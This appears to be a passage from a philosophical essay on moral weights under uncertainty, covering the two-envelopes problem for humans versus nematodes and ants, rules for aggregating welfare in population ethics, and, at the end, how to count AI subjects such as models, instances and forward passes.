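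Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that a person who cares about making a difference cares about her own role in the world, not about how well the world goes. Clatterbuck replies that a person can care whether an action is futile without caring who performs it. If the future might go a thousand ways, it may matter how many of them an action improves, as well as how much it improves the best of them.

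This attitude also depends on which projects a person considers together. Clatterbuck imagines a donor, Shane, who won't fund shrimp alone at a 10 percent chance of sentience but might divide his money among shrimp, honeybees and three other insects, each also at 10 percent. Shane puts the chance that at least one gift makes a difference at 50 percent. If the five chances are independent, the correct figure is about 41 percent. If sentience evolved once and either all five inherited it or none did, the chance is still 10 percent, the same as for funding shrimp alone.

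## The choice of unit when weights are uncertain

A person who can't decide between rules for weighting animals might give each rule a credence, or degree of belief, and average the weights. The result depends on whose welfare the person fixes at 1. Small animals usually dominate if it is the human's, but the same beliefs can make humans dominate if it is the small animal's.

Tomasik works through this problem in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the site Reducing Suffering. He credits DanielLC with pointing out in 2009 that the argument for small brains can be reversed, and Carl Shulman with comparing it in 2013 to an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, so on average it is worth 1.25 times yours and you should switch.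 But you would have reasoned the same way if you had picked the other envelope.

If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, switching either gains or loses $10. "The amount in my envelope" is $10 if switching gains money and $20 if it loses money, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed unit.

### The same beliefs with two units

Suppose someone gives 50 percent credence to the view that a nematode counts as much as a human, and 50 percent to the view that it counts one trillionth as much. The table compares one human with 54 billion nematodes, which is about the number of soil nematodes per human.

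| | Human, if weights are equal | Nematodes, if weights are equal | Human, if a nematode counts 10^-12 | Nematodes, if a nematode counts 10^-12 | Average for the human | Average for the nematodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fixed at 1 | 1 | 54 billion | 1 | 0.054 | 1 | 27 billion |
| Nematode fixed at 1 | 1 | 54 billion | 1 trillion | 54 billion | 500 billion | 54 billion |

If we fix a human's weight at 1, a nematode's expected weight is 0.5, and nematodes together outweigh humanity by 27 billion to one. If we instead fix a nematode's weight at 1, a human's expected weight is 5 × 10^11, and humanity outweighs nematodes by about nine to one.

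The person's beliefs are the same in both rows. Nematodes outweigh humans 54 billion to one if weights are equal, and humans outweigh nematodes about 18 to one if a nematode counts 10^-12 as much as a human. But changing the unit multiplies both numbers under the second view by a trillion, which gives that view far more influence on the average. Multiplying them by about 57 billion instead would produce a tie.

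### Why a small credence in equal weights is enough

When a human's weight is fixed at 1, views that favour humans can lower a nematode's expected weight only so far, because the nematode's weight can't fall below zero. If such a view already sets the weight at 10^-12, lowering it to 10^-20 hardly changes the expected weight. Views that favour nematodes, however, can raise it a great deal. If someone has a credence of p in equal weights, a nematode's expected weight is at least p, whatever the person thinks about the other possibilities.

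Nematodes therefore outweigh humanity whenever p, the credence in equal weights, is above their break-even weight of 1 in 54 billion. If p is one in a million, their total is 54,000 times humanity's, even if the person is otherwise sure that nematodes count for nothing. For soil ants, p must exceed 1 in 6 million. These thresholds depend only on the number of animals, so evidence about ants or nematodes matters only if it can push p below the threshold.

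With the nematode as the unit, the example reverses and humans dominate once credence in the view that a nematode counts 10^-12 as much as a human exceeds 5.4 percent. More extreme views need even less credence to have this effect. Reducing Suffering mentions the possibility that weight grows exponentially with the number of neurons, in which case a person with 0.00001 percent more neurons than everyone else would matter more than all other humans combined.

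The choice of unit doesn't matter if every rule the person considers favours the same side. Someone who is sure that ants and nematodes are sentient, and puts all their credence on neuron exponents between 0 and 1, gets the same winner with any unit. The choice can matter when they give some credence to a weight of zero or to exponents above the break-even values, about 1.23 for ants and 1.27 for nematodes.

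### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. He imagines someone who values only the number of neurons firing per second in certain pleasure centres of the brain. Scientists have measured this in humans and set the human figure at 1. They know less about elephants, and think two elephants together are equally likely to have half the human figure or twice it. The elephants' expected figure is 1.25, so making two elephants happy is better than making one human happy. Using the elephants as the unit would repeat the envelope mistake, because their figure varies between the two cases.

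The case is different if the person knows all the facts about both brains but can't decide what to value. Under one set of values, two elephants matter half as much as a human, and under another they matter twice as much. With the human fixed at 1 and equal credence in each set, the average again favours the elephants, 1.25 to 1. But multiplying every number in the first set by a thousand wouldn't change the choices of someone who fully accepts it. The average would then favour the human, 500.5 to 251. Tomasik sees no correct way to choose between the two scales, because nothing outside the two sets of values determines how much a unit of one is worth in the other.

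He concludes that one can multiply by a probability of sentience, as long as it reflects doubt about facts, but should not average over weights that reflect doubt about values. For example, the calculation can include a 10 percent chance that ants feel nothing, but it can include a 10 percent inclination to ignore neuron counts only if one also picks a scale.

The disagreement is then about whether uncertainty over moral weights concerns values or facts. Reducing Suffering's essay on brain size calls the amount of conscious emotion in a brain a measure "that we decide upon", which makes the uncertainty about values. Someone who thinks that the intensity of a worm's pain is a fact, and that neuron counts are evidence about it, can treat much of the same uncertainty as factual. Equality and proportionality would then be rival hypotheses about how strongly the worm feels rather than opinions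 about how much to care.

### Fixing the human

The most common defence of the human unit is that people know human experience directly. Someone with a toothache knows how bad it is without knowing how many neurons are involved, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make it hurt less. The hypotheses therefore differ only about the nematode's experience, and the human's can stay at 1. If this is right, nematodes and ants both dominate at the tiny credences given above, and avoiding that result requires rejecting expected value for small probabilities.

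This defence also explains why the nematode is a poor unit. Nobody knows what a nematode's worst moment is like, or whether nematodes have experiences at all. If there is any chance that a nematode's weight is zero, then fixing it at 1 means there is a chance that a human's weight is infinite, so the human's expected weight is not finite.

But the defence doesn't cover everything that might make a human's weight vary. Introspection shows how a toothache feels, but it may not show how large the experience is, if larger brains have larger experiences as well as more intense ones. Someone unsure whether brain size has this effect is unsure about the human's weight as well as the worm's.

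The value of helping a human can also depend on which moral theory is true. The forum post *multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives an example with two equally likely possibilities. If only pleasure and pain matter, a global health project produces 1 unit of value and an animal welfare project produces 500. If people's wish to go on living matters too, the figures are 1,000 and 1. The health project has the higher average, 500.5 to 250.5, even though the animal project is 500 times better in the first case. The post's author says he would lose most of his interest in saving lives if he believed that only pleasure and pain mattered. For him, fixing the value of helping a human at 1 under both theories would leave out most of what matters in helping people.

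The same post shows how an average of ratios can mislead. Two projects are each equally likely to produce 1 or 1,000 units per dollar, independently of each other. The average ratio of one project's value to the other's is about 250, whichever project is used as the unit. A donor should compare the projects by their average difference, which is zero. The average ratio is a safe guide only if the project used as the unit has the same value in every case.

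Another objection appeals to symmetry. Suppose humans meet aliens they know little about, and think an alien's pain is equally likely to be half or twice as bad as a human's. If humans fix their own pain at 1, they should give an alien's pain 1.25 times as much weight. The aliens, reasoning the same way, should give more weight to human pain. Each side could then make sacrifices to help the other when both would do better by helping their own. A defender can reply that each side has private evidence about its own pain, so they don't have to agree. Nematodes don't compare themselves with us, so no such disagreement arises with them. Still, the example shows that the human unit's advantage comes from who is reasoning, not from any fact about nematodes.

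### Comparing rules without a shared unit

If the rules have no unit in common, one option is to give them equal stakes artificially. The zero-one rule sets the worst possible outcome under each rule at 0 and the best at 1. Suppose the best outcome is that all humans and all soil nematodes fare well. If a nematode counts as much as a human, helping every nematode covers almost the whole distance from 0 to 1. If a nematode counts 10^-12 as much, helping every nematode covers 5 percent of it. With equal credence in the two views, helping all nematodes scores about 0.53 and helping all humans about 0.47, so the lead of 27 billion to one almost disappears.

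Tomasik doesn't accept this rule in general. Under it, someone torn between caring only about their own welfare and caring about all animals would usually have to act selfishly, because it is much easier to get close to the best outcome for oneself than for every animal on Earth. It is also unclear what counts as the best possible outcome, and some theories have no upper limit on value.

He prefers a moral parliament, in which delegates for each view get influence in proportion to one's credence in it and bargain over how to use money and time. With 1 percent credence in equal weights, the delegates for that view would control about 1 percent of the budget, however high the stakes are on that view. Nobody has to decide whether nematodes outweigh humanity overall. However, the delegates for every rule under which small animals come out ahead would vote for them, so someone who mostly believes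 in exponents of 1 or below would still give ants and nematodes most of the budget.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, ran into the same difficulty with chickens. In a 2018 post for the organization, Holden Karnofsky considered two views, one on which a chicken counts at least 1 percent as much as a human and one on which chickens count for nothing. If the unit is human lives improved, a credence above 10 percent in the first view gives a chicken more than 0.1 percent of a human's weight, enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If the unit is chicken lives improved, a credence above 10 percent in the second view has nearly the same effect as certainty. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but was troubled that he had no clear principle for choosing it. He added that some people ignore animals because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight, and that answering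 them with an average of such estimates assumes they are wrong.

The organisation decided to divide its money into separate funds that would each follow a different view. Karnofsky also proposed giving priority to unusually good opportunities, whichever fund they fall under. In his example, campaigns for hens look 2,500 times as cost-effective as the best ordinary charities for people, and a newly found treatment for a rare disease is 1,000 times as cost-effective as those charities. Averaging across the views would always favour the hens, but Karnofsky's principle favours paying for the treatment. The drawback of dividing the money is that the size of each fund becomes a matter of judgement, and an opportunity counts as outstanding only by comparison with the usual opportunities in its own fund.

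### Medians and geometric means

Another approach is to use an average that is less sensitive to extreme numbers. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has 99 percent credence in saving the most lives and 1 percent credence in an absolute duty to rescue the person it can see. One room holds a person who has collapsed, and another has an even chance of holding four people. The theory that favours saving the most lives scores the first room −2 and the second −1, a slight preference for the second. The duty scores them −1,000 and −10,000. The ordinary weighted averages are about −12 and −101, so the robot chooses the first room, following a theory in which it has only 1 percent credence.

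The team proves that ranking options by their weighted average always has this problem. It proposes comparing medians, or averages that leave out the most extreme scores at each end, and shows that the median is not fanatical at all. Both proposals assume that the theories already share a scale, so they limit the influence of extreme numbers but don't explain where those numbers come from.

In the nematode example, the median follows whichever view has more than half the credence, and it gives the same answer with either unit. But if credence in equal weights rises from 49 to 51 percent, nematodes go from 0.054 times humanity's total to 54 billion times. The median also should not be applied to factual doubt about sentience. If someone gives ants a 30 percent chance of being sentient, the ants' median weight is zero, and a substantial chance of suffering on an enormous scale is ignored. It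 works better to multiply by the probability of sentience under each rule and then take the median across rules. On Duffy's mean probabilities of sentience, ants and nematodes would then both outweigh humanity for anyone with more than half their credence on exponents below about 1.13.

Leaving out extremes doesn't solve the problem of units. Suppose someone with 10 percent credence in equal weights drops the top and bottom 5 percent. Half of that credence remains, so nematodes' total is 3 billion times humanity's if the human is the unit, but humanity's total is about 17 times theirs if the nematode is the unit.

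A geometric mean gives the same answer with either unit. The geometric mean of weights of 1 and 10^-12 is 10^-6, which makes nematodes' total 54,000 times humanity's. Humanity's total would be larger only if the credence in 10^-12 were above about 89 percent. When the rules differ only in their neuron exponent, the geometric mean gives the same result as averaging the exponents.

The table gives equal credence to exponents of 0.5 and 2, and assumes that the animals are certainly sentient.

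| Method | Soil ants' total, relative to humanity | Soil nematodes' total, relative to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Average, human fixed at 1 | 5,300 times | 1.6 million times |
| Average, small animal fixed at 1 | 1/9,500 | 1/750,000 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 times | 1.5 times |
| Zero-one rule | about equal | about equal |

The average exponent is 1.25, just above the break-even exponent for ants and just below the one for nematodes. The geometric mean therefore puts humans ahead of ants but behind nematodes. A slightly different credence would reverse either result.

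The geometric mean is fanatical too, but against small animals. Any credence in a weight of zero makes the mean zero. A 1 percent credence in a weight of 10^-1000 lowers the mean ten-billionfold, more than enough to cancel the lead of 54,000. Someone could exclude such extreme rules, but would need a reason that doesn't also exclude equal weights.

The geometric mean also leads to bad decisions when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts. If a rescue is equally likely to save one person or 100, the geometric mean is 10, so it ranks below a rescue that is certain to save 11. A team that repeatedly chose the certain rescue would save far fewer people than one that used the ordinary average of 50.5. The geometric mean is therefore a candidate only for uncertainty about values, and anyone who uses it for moral weights has to decide first how much of the uncertainty about a nematode is about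 values.

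## Whether small amounts of welfare add up

Every total so far assumes additive aggregation, the view that a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. Break-even weights compare two such sums, so they have no meaning for someone who rejects this view. That person can accept every count and every weight and still deny that soil animals outweigh humanity.

### The repugnant and rebugnant conclusions

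In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that adding up welfare leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living" (quoted in Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and colleagues, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, 2021).

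Sebo argues in small steps that a large enough population with very little pleasure each can be better than a smaller, much happier one. Population A has one million people with one million units of pleasure each. Population B has two million people with 999,999 units each. B seems better, since twice as many people are almost exactly as happy. Four million people with 999,998 units seem better still, and then eight million with 999,997. Eventually everyone has a single unit, and the number of people has about 301,000 digits. (The last step needs slightly more than a doubling, because going from two units to one halves everyone's pleasure.) Far fewer people would be enough to exceed population A's total of a trillion units, since just over a trillion people with one unit each would have more.

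In the rebugnant version, ants take the place of the barely happy people. People seldom face such a choice, because it would mean choosing between creating a few humans and creating a great many ants whose lives were good on the whole.

In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses a fictional case that meets these conditions. In Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, an engineer redesigns a gall gnat to be as happy as possible. The larvae eat kelp for a few days. The adults have no mouths and can't avoid predators, but they spend their few hours of life in intense joy and die before it wears off. They are all female and reproduce without mating, so the system runs by itself.

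Schwitzgebel supposes that a yayfly has only a 0.1 percent chance of being sentient and, if it is, gets one-millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime. He also supposes that a hundred million yayflies a day cost as much as sustaining one person for a day, and that a person lives 100,000 days. The resources for one human life would then produce 10^13 yayflies, with an expected pleasure of 10,000 human lifetimes. (Schwitzgebel gives the answer as 1,000, but his figures multiply to 10,000.)

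He invites readers who dislike this result to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. A commenter replied that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough, because anyone who thinks it important to promote the general welfare faces the same result. Similarly, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, the repugnant conclusion is a problem for every theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal. That is right but incomplete, because a person can think that welfare matters without measuring it by a sum.

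### Creating beings and helping beings

Parfit's and Sebo's cases are about which population to bring into existence. The trolley case, with ten million ants on one track and a neighbour on the other, is about which existing beings to save. The two questions can have different answers. Someone might think that nobody loses anything if 10^19 happy insects never live, but that living ants have a claim to be spared.

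The difference matters because some of the best-known alternatives to adding up welfare change the answer only when we are deciding whether to create beings. If the same beings will exist whatever we do, average welfare is the total divided by a fixed number, so the option with the higher total also has the higher average. Subtracting a fixed amount for each individual doesn't change the ranking either. Neither approach therefore supports a person who wants to save the neighbour.

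But many practical questions about small animals are about bringing them into existence. For example, Grilo's estimates for farmland depend on how many soil animals come to exist.

If we could create either 8.1 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, or 10^19 insects, each with a lifetime welfare of one-billionth, someone who adds up welfare would choose the insects. Their total welfare would be 10 billion, compared with 8.1 billion for the people.

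### Goods that no number can match

John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are superior in quality to others. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define this idea precisely in *Millian Superiorities*. An object A is superior to B if one A is better than any number of Bs. A is weakly superior to B if some number of As is better than any number of Bs.

The simplest rule of this kind is lexical superiority, which works like alphabetical order:

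value = (higher goods, lower goods)

The population with more higher goods is better, and lower goods matter only when two populations have equal amounts of higher goods. If human lives contain higher goods and insect lives don't, a population of 8.1 billion people is better than one of 10^19 insects, or of any larger number.

The main objection is a sequence argument. Imagine a series of lives that begins with a flourishing human life and ends with an ant's, each only slightly worse than the one before. Suppose that three of each life are always at least as good as one of the life before it. Then nine of the third life are at least as good as the human life, and so are 3^19, or 1.16 billion, of the twentieth. There are about 1.2 billion soil arthropods for every person, so they would outweigh humanity if nineteen such steps separated their lives from a human one. Anyone who says that no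 number of ants can match one person must therefore hold that, somewhere in the series, no number of lives of one kind can match a single life that is only slightly better.

The proof depends on independence, the principle that replacing a part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show what can happen without it. Suppose three objects have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before. Any number of 2s is then worth less than 4 in total, so one 5 is better than any number of 2s. The series reaches this superiority without a sharp break between neighbours, since three 3s, at 5.25, are better than one 5, and three 2s, at 3.5, are better than one 3.

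Even so, a milder break remains. In the example, two 5s are worth 7.5, more than any number of 3s. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that every such series contains a pair of neighbours like this, as long as any two objects can be ranked and the ranking is consistent. They disagree about what follows. One could conclude that a series of small losses never leads to something radically worse, so the supposed superiorities are illusions. One could also accept that a life can be only slightly worse than another and still be weakly inferior to it.

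Lexical superiority also has strange implications when outcomes are uncertain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that a gamble with any chance of a higher good may rank above every lower good. This rule would put a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving one human life ahead of the certain relief of every insect on Earth. It can also favour insects, because if there is more than a 1 in 1.2 billion chance that each of 10^19 insects has as much of the higher good as a person, their expected total is larger than humanity's.

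Knutsson points out in an introductory essay that lexical superiority can also hold between bads, or between bads and goods. If no amount of happiness can make up for agony, no number of yayflies can make up for one person's torture. But if ants can be in agony, relieving that agony takes priority over any increase in human happiness.

### Critical levels

Another approach is to count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level c:

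value = sum of (welfare − c)

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) classify this view as additive because each life still contributes separately. With c = 0.01, a person with a welfare of 1 contributes 0.99, and a barely happy insect contributes about −0.01. Together, 10^19 such insects contribute about −10^17, a negative total some 12 million times the size of humanity's positive one.

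The critical level therefore avoids the rebugnant conclusion by counting the insects' existence as extremely bad. The yayflies that could replace one human life would have an expected value of about −100 million. Whether the insects are happy hardly matters, because a welfare of one-billionth below zero gives nearly the same total, about −10^17, as one-billionth above it. Someone who accepts this critical level has an enormous reason to want fewer soil animals, even without knowing whether their lives are good. Insects would dominate in one direction or the other unless c were within about 8 × 10^-10 of the average insect's welfare.

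A positive critical level also implies the strong sadistic conclusion that, however miserable a population is, some population of beings with good lives is worse. Suppose 8.1 billion people live in torment, each with a welfare of −1. With a critical level of 0.01, their total is about −8.2 billion. About 820 billion barely happy insects would be worse, and that many arthropods live under roughly four square kilometres of boreal forest.

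Tarsney and Thomas mention two ways for additive views to escape both the repugnant and the strong sadistic conclusion. One is lexical superiority, and the other is to allow that some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A critical range does this by using every value of c between, say, 0 and 0.01, and ranking one outcome above another only if it is better at all of them. In the example, the insect population is better at c = 0 and the human population is better at c = 0.01, so the two are incomparable.

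Incomparability does not restore humanity's importance, however, because even large changes in human welfare can fail to settle a choice that involves the insects. Suppose a policy would create the 10^19 insects and also reduce the welfare of all 8.1 billion people from 1 to 0. The policy is an improvement of 1.9 billion with c = 0 and a loss of about 10^17 with c = 0.01. Because it is an improvement at one of these values, it isn't worse than doing nothing. If the policy doubled human welfare instead, it would still be a loss with c = 0.01, so it wouldn't be better than doing nothing.

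### Extra weight for the worst-off

Some people reject simply adding up welfare because the total doesn't reflect who is badly off. Prioritarians give a gain in welfare more weight the worse off its recipient is. They add up a function of each individual's welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root.

This strengthens the position of small animals. The square root of one-billionth is about 0.00003, so the 10^19 insects in the example have a total value of 3.2 × 10^14, about 39,000 times that of the people. A prioritarian could avoid this by measuring how badly off an animal is relative to the best life possible for its species. A thriving ant would then have no special priority.

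Rank-discounted views order everyone from worst-off to best-off and give each a smaller weight than the one before. In the version that Tarsney and Thomas examine most closely, each weight is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number below 1. Even if that number is 0.9999999999, a person who ranks above 10^19 insects has a weight that begins with over 400 million zeros after the decimal point. The rule also leads to what Tarsney and Thomas call the snobbish conclusion, which they think "seems crazy". If enough existing beings are slightly happier than a new being with an excellent life would be, adding that being can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives would compensate.

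### Diminishing value and averages

One could also hold that extra lives matter less and less. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain, Parfit suggested that adding lives of low quality might always improve the world but never beyond a finite limit. For insects, a rule of this kind is:

value of insects = L × T ÷ (T + L)

If the insects' total welfare is 10 billion and the limit on their value is one billion, their value is about 909 million, roughly a ninth of humanity's 8.1 billion. Even with a trillion times as many insects, their value would stay below one billion.

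The drawback is that an insect's importance depends on how many others there are. With these figures, a small benefit to one ant counts 1/121 as much as it would if there were hardly any other insects. If astronomers discovered a planet full of happy ants, people would have less reason to spare the ants in their own gardens. The same rule for suffering would imply that hurting one more animal hardly matters when enough are already in pain. Someone who applies a limit to insects but not to humans also has to justify the difference.

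On average views, the value of a population is its total welfare divided by its size. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which ten billion people exist at a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if we can create more than about 6.7 billion, but on the average view, raising the existing people to 2 is better however many we could create.

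Variable-value views fall between the two. They value a population at its average welfare multiplied by a number that grows with the population's size but levels off. Suppose this number equals the population size up to a maximum of ten billion. Humanity alone then has a value of 8.1 billion. Adding the 10^19 barely happy insects lowers the average to 1.8 billionths and the value of the whole population to about 18. Like critical-level views, average and variable-value views can therefore imply that adding happy insects would be a catastrophe.

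### When the unaffected population is huge

These results change when the sum includes everyone who has ever lived. On average views, the value of a new life depends on the welfare of beings it will never affect, such as ancient Egyptians or aliens in another galaxy. Tarsney and Thomas call these beings the background population. They show that when this population is large enough, the average view gives the same rankings as a critical-level view whose critical level, c, equals the background population's average welfare.

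The reason is a short calculation. If we add a group to the background, the average changes by:

(the group's total welfare − c × its size) ÷ (the group's size + the background's size)

When the background population is enormous, the denominator is nearly the same for every group we might add, so only the numerator matters, and that is the critical-level formula. The same holds for variable-value views, because their multiplier has levelled off by then.

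Tarsney and Thomas estimate the size of the background population conservatively. Assuming 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time and a tenth of them die each year, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. At least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived over the past 500 million years. Most of these animals were small and died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero.

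If we assume that average is exactly zero, which population is better to create on the average view depends on which dead animals we count in the background. If we count only the mammals, creating the people is better than creating the insects, by 13 to 1. If we count all the vertebrates, creating the insects is better, by about 10 billion to 8.1 billion. The table shows which population is better to create on each view.

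| View | If no one else has ever lived | With 5 × 10^20 past vertebrates averaging zero |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Insects | Insects |
| Priority to the worse off (square root) | Insects | Insects |
| Lexical superiority of human goods | People | People |
| Critical level of 0.01 | People | People |
| Critical range from 0 to 0.01 | Neither | Neither |
| Average | People | Insects |
| Variable value (levels off at ten billion) | People | Insects |

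Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of the background population may be slightly negative if most past animals suffered more than they enjoyed. The average view would then have a negative critical level, so adding lives that are bad, but less bad than the average, would count as an improvement. If the background population consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations instead, its average welfare could be anything.

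A defender might count small animals as less than one individual each. Tarsney and Thomas reply that weighting mammals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons still leaves a background population of about 10^13, a thousand times the number of living people. This reply is strong for many choices among humans but not for the example here, because 10^13 is too small to swamp 10^19 insects unless the insects also count for less.

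Another possible defence is to ignore everyone our choices can't affect, including the dead. Tarsney and Thomas show that two agents who both do this can work against each other. Agent A chooses first and can create either a being with a welfare of 0, who dies before agent B chooses, or a being with a welfare of −1, who lives at the same time as the beings B creates. B can create either three beings at 5 or one at 6. If A creates the being at 0, B ignores it and creates the one at 6, so the average from A's standpoint is 3. If A creates the being at −1, B creates the three at 5 because that gives a higher average, which is 3.5. A therefore creates the being at −1, although both agents would have preferred the being at 0 followed by the three at 5.

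People who follow the average view are also open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way follows the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy follows the total view. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of tiny, short-lived animals with almost no feelings and send us proof. Because this would bring average welfare close to zero, we would start to act as if we followed the total view. Tarsney and Thomas don't give this objection much weight, because nearly everyone is open to some kind of exploitation.

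### Small claims and large claims

Most people who have to choose whom to help also add up welfare, even when they disagree about how to weight it. Sebo contrasts Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan on whether to save an elephant or a mouse. Singer puts the elephant first only because it can suffer more, while Kagan also gives it a higher moral status. On both views, enough mice would balance the elephant. If the elephant can suffer 100 times as much as a mouse, it takes 100 mice on Singer's view. If a mouse also has a tenth of the elephant's moral status, it takes 1,000 on Kagan's.

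Limited aggregation is the view that claims add up only if they are large enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. A simple version is:

a claim counts only if it is at least r times the strongest competing claim

Suppose r is one-thousandth and an ant's claim not to die is one-millionth as strong as a person's. In the trolley case, the ants' claims are a thousand times too small to count, so the neighbour comes first however many ants are on the track. But two hundred people who would each lose something worth a hundredth of a life can still outweigh one person who would die.

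This fits ordinary judgement better than any view that simply adds up welfare. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post worries similarly that ten thousand mild headaches might outweigh an hour of torture, and wonders whether limited aggregation could avoid that result.

However, the protection covers only the most important human interests. Suppose avoiding a headache is worth one hundred-thousandth of a life. An ant's death is a tenth as large, so it counts, and ten million ant deaths would outweigh one headache by a million to one. Few human decisions that harm insects save a life directly, and in most of the others the harm to ants could still outweigh the human benefit. The protection also disappears if ants matter more than one-millionth as much as humans. With a neuron exponent of 0.4, an ant has a weight of 1 in 160, which is above the threshold, so 161 ants would outweigh the neighbour.

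The utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross has argued that enough headaches can outweigh a death, and he replies to limited aggregation with a series of small steps. With the same figures, the steps could go as follows.

1. It is better to spare 200 people a loss worth a hundredth of a life each than to save one life, since 200 hundredths is 2.
2. For each of those 200 losses, it is better to spare 200 people a loss worth a ten-thousandth. That makes 40,000 people.
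3. For each of those 40,000 losses, it is better to save 200 ants. That makes eight million ants.

In each step, every smaller claim is a hundredth the size of the larger one, which is enough for it to count. If "better than" is transitive, saving eight million ants is better than saving one person. But in a direct comparison, the ants' claims are too small to count, so saving the person is better.

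A defender of limited aggregation can accept that A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, or say that which claims count depends on the available options. If all four groups need help at once, every claim is compared with that of the person who would die, and the ants' claims are too weak to count. The priority between two groups can then change when a third group appears, even if nobody helps the third group. Norcross also argues that people already trade lives for small benefits. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people accept the deaths in exchange for faster journeys.

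### Whether there is a sum at all

All these rules start with numbers for the welfare of people and insects but combine them differently. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to combining them at all. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that whatever is good is good for someone. My pleasure is good for me and yours is good for you, but the sum of the two isn't good for anyone. Sebo cites her book when he mentions the option of denying that human and ant welfare can be compared.

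If Korsgaard is right, neither humanity nor a population of ten billion billion insects outweighs the other. She doubts that it makes sense to call people more important than other animals, since things are important only to someone. Her view therefore doesn't support the usual ranking of humans above other animals.

Korsgaard's view also leaves open how to justify saving five strangers rather than one, as most people would. One could do so without adding up welfare by letting each stranger's claim cancel one on the other side and acting on the claims that remain. But if an ant's claim cancels a person's, two ants' claims outweigh one person's. If it doesn't, this method requires deciding how much smaller an ant's claim is, which is the comparison Korsgaard's view was meant to avoid.

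The economist John Quiggin raises a different objection in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023). He regards utilitarianism as a political philosophy about how to share resources in a community, and utility as a theoretical construct for comparing allocations, not a number in people's heads that anyone could measure and add up. He argues that failing to see this is at the heart of Parfit's problem.

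This removes the idea that a nematode has a tiny amount of something that a person has a lot of, but we still have to choose when a policy helps people at the expense of insects. If sparing some number of insects would justify a loss to one person, that number has the same effect as a moral weight. If no number would, the sequence argument applies.

### Whether a theory has to avoid the conclusion

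Most of the alternatives above are attractive because people want to avoid the repugnant conclusion. According to *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, many scholars in the field think a theory must avoid it. But the paper also lists several, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Michael Huemer, who suggest that the conclusion may be acceptable.

In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, including Sebo, published a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* They wrote that the problem now receives too much attention, that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the main goal of research on population ethics, and that a theory can be at least minimally adequate even if it implies the conclusion. Their reasons differed, since some believe the conclusion is true, some are undecided, and others think it makes no sense.

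The agreement of Zuber and colleagues removes a quick way to dismiss the total view, but it offers little new argument that the view is correct. It also concerns populations of people, and someone can accept that a trillion barely happy people would be better than ten billion very happy ones and still doubt that ant pleasures belong on the same scale as human happiness.

Sebo has another reason to distrust the feeling of repugnance. He expects that the population with the most welfare would consist of either many beings much smaller than us or a few much larger ones. The larger beings would resemble philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much happiness from resources that maximising total happiness means giving it everything. But much larger beings would see a world full of humans as the repugnant conclusion, and much smaller beings would see humans as utility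 monsters.

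## Counting AI processes

Estimates of the number of soil nematodes may be wrong by a factor of ten, but each worm is clearly one animal. It is less obvious what to count as one AI system, because a company can run a single language model, a program that writes text one short piece at a time, on thousands of machines and in millions of conversations. Anyone who wants to multiply the number of AI subjects by a weight first has to decide what counts as one subject.

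According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), debates about machine consciousness usually don't specify what "the AI" is. People say that the AI fears a shutdown, but it is unclear what the term refers to when a company can copy the model, restore it from a saved version and move it to other hardware.

### What counts as one AI subject

Suppose a company runs one model on 10,000 groups of chips. Each group handles 100 conversations at a time, and in each conversation the model produces 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Each token takes one forward pass, which is one run through the whole network. The company then has one model, 10,000 running copies, a million simultaneous conversations, and 50 million forward passes per second, or about 4.3 trillion a day.

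*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments for each of these candidates. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to the next. A running copy on particular hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas between two steps, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

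Many philosophers therefore prefer to count virtual instances. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Because some services switch models partway through a conversation, Chalmers identifies the subject with the whole thread, including every model used in it.

Birch denies that any of these is a conscious subject that lasts through a conversation. He thinks only a single forward pass or a physical machine could plausibly be conscious. In his view, the only links between one pass and the next are the transcript and the fact that the same model processes it, and these are too little to make one continuing mind.

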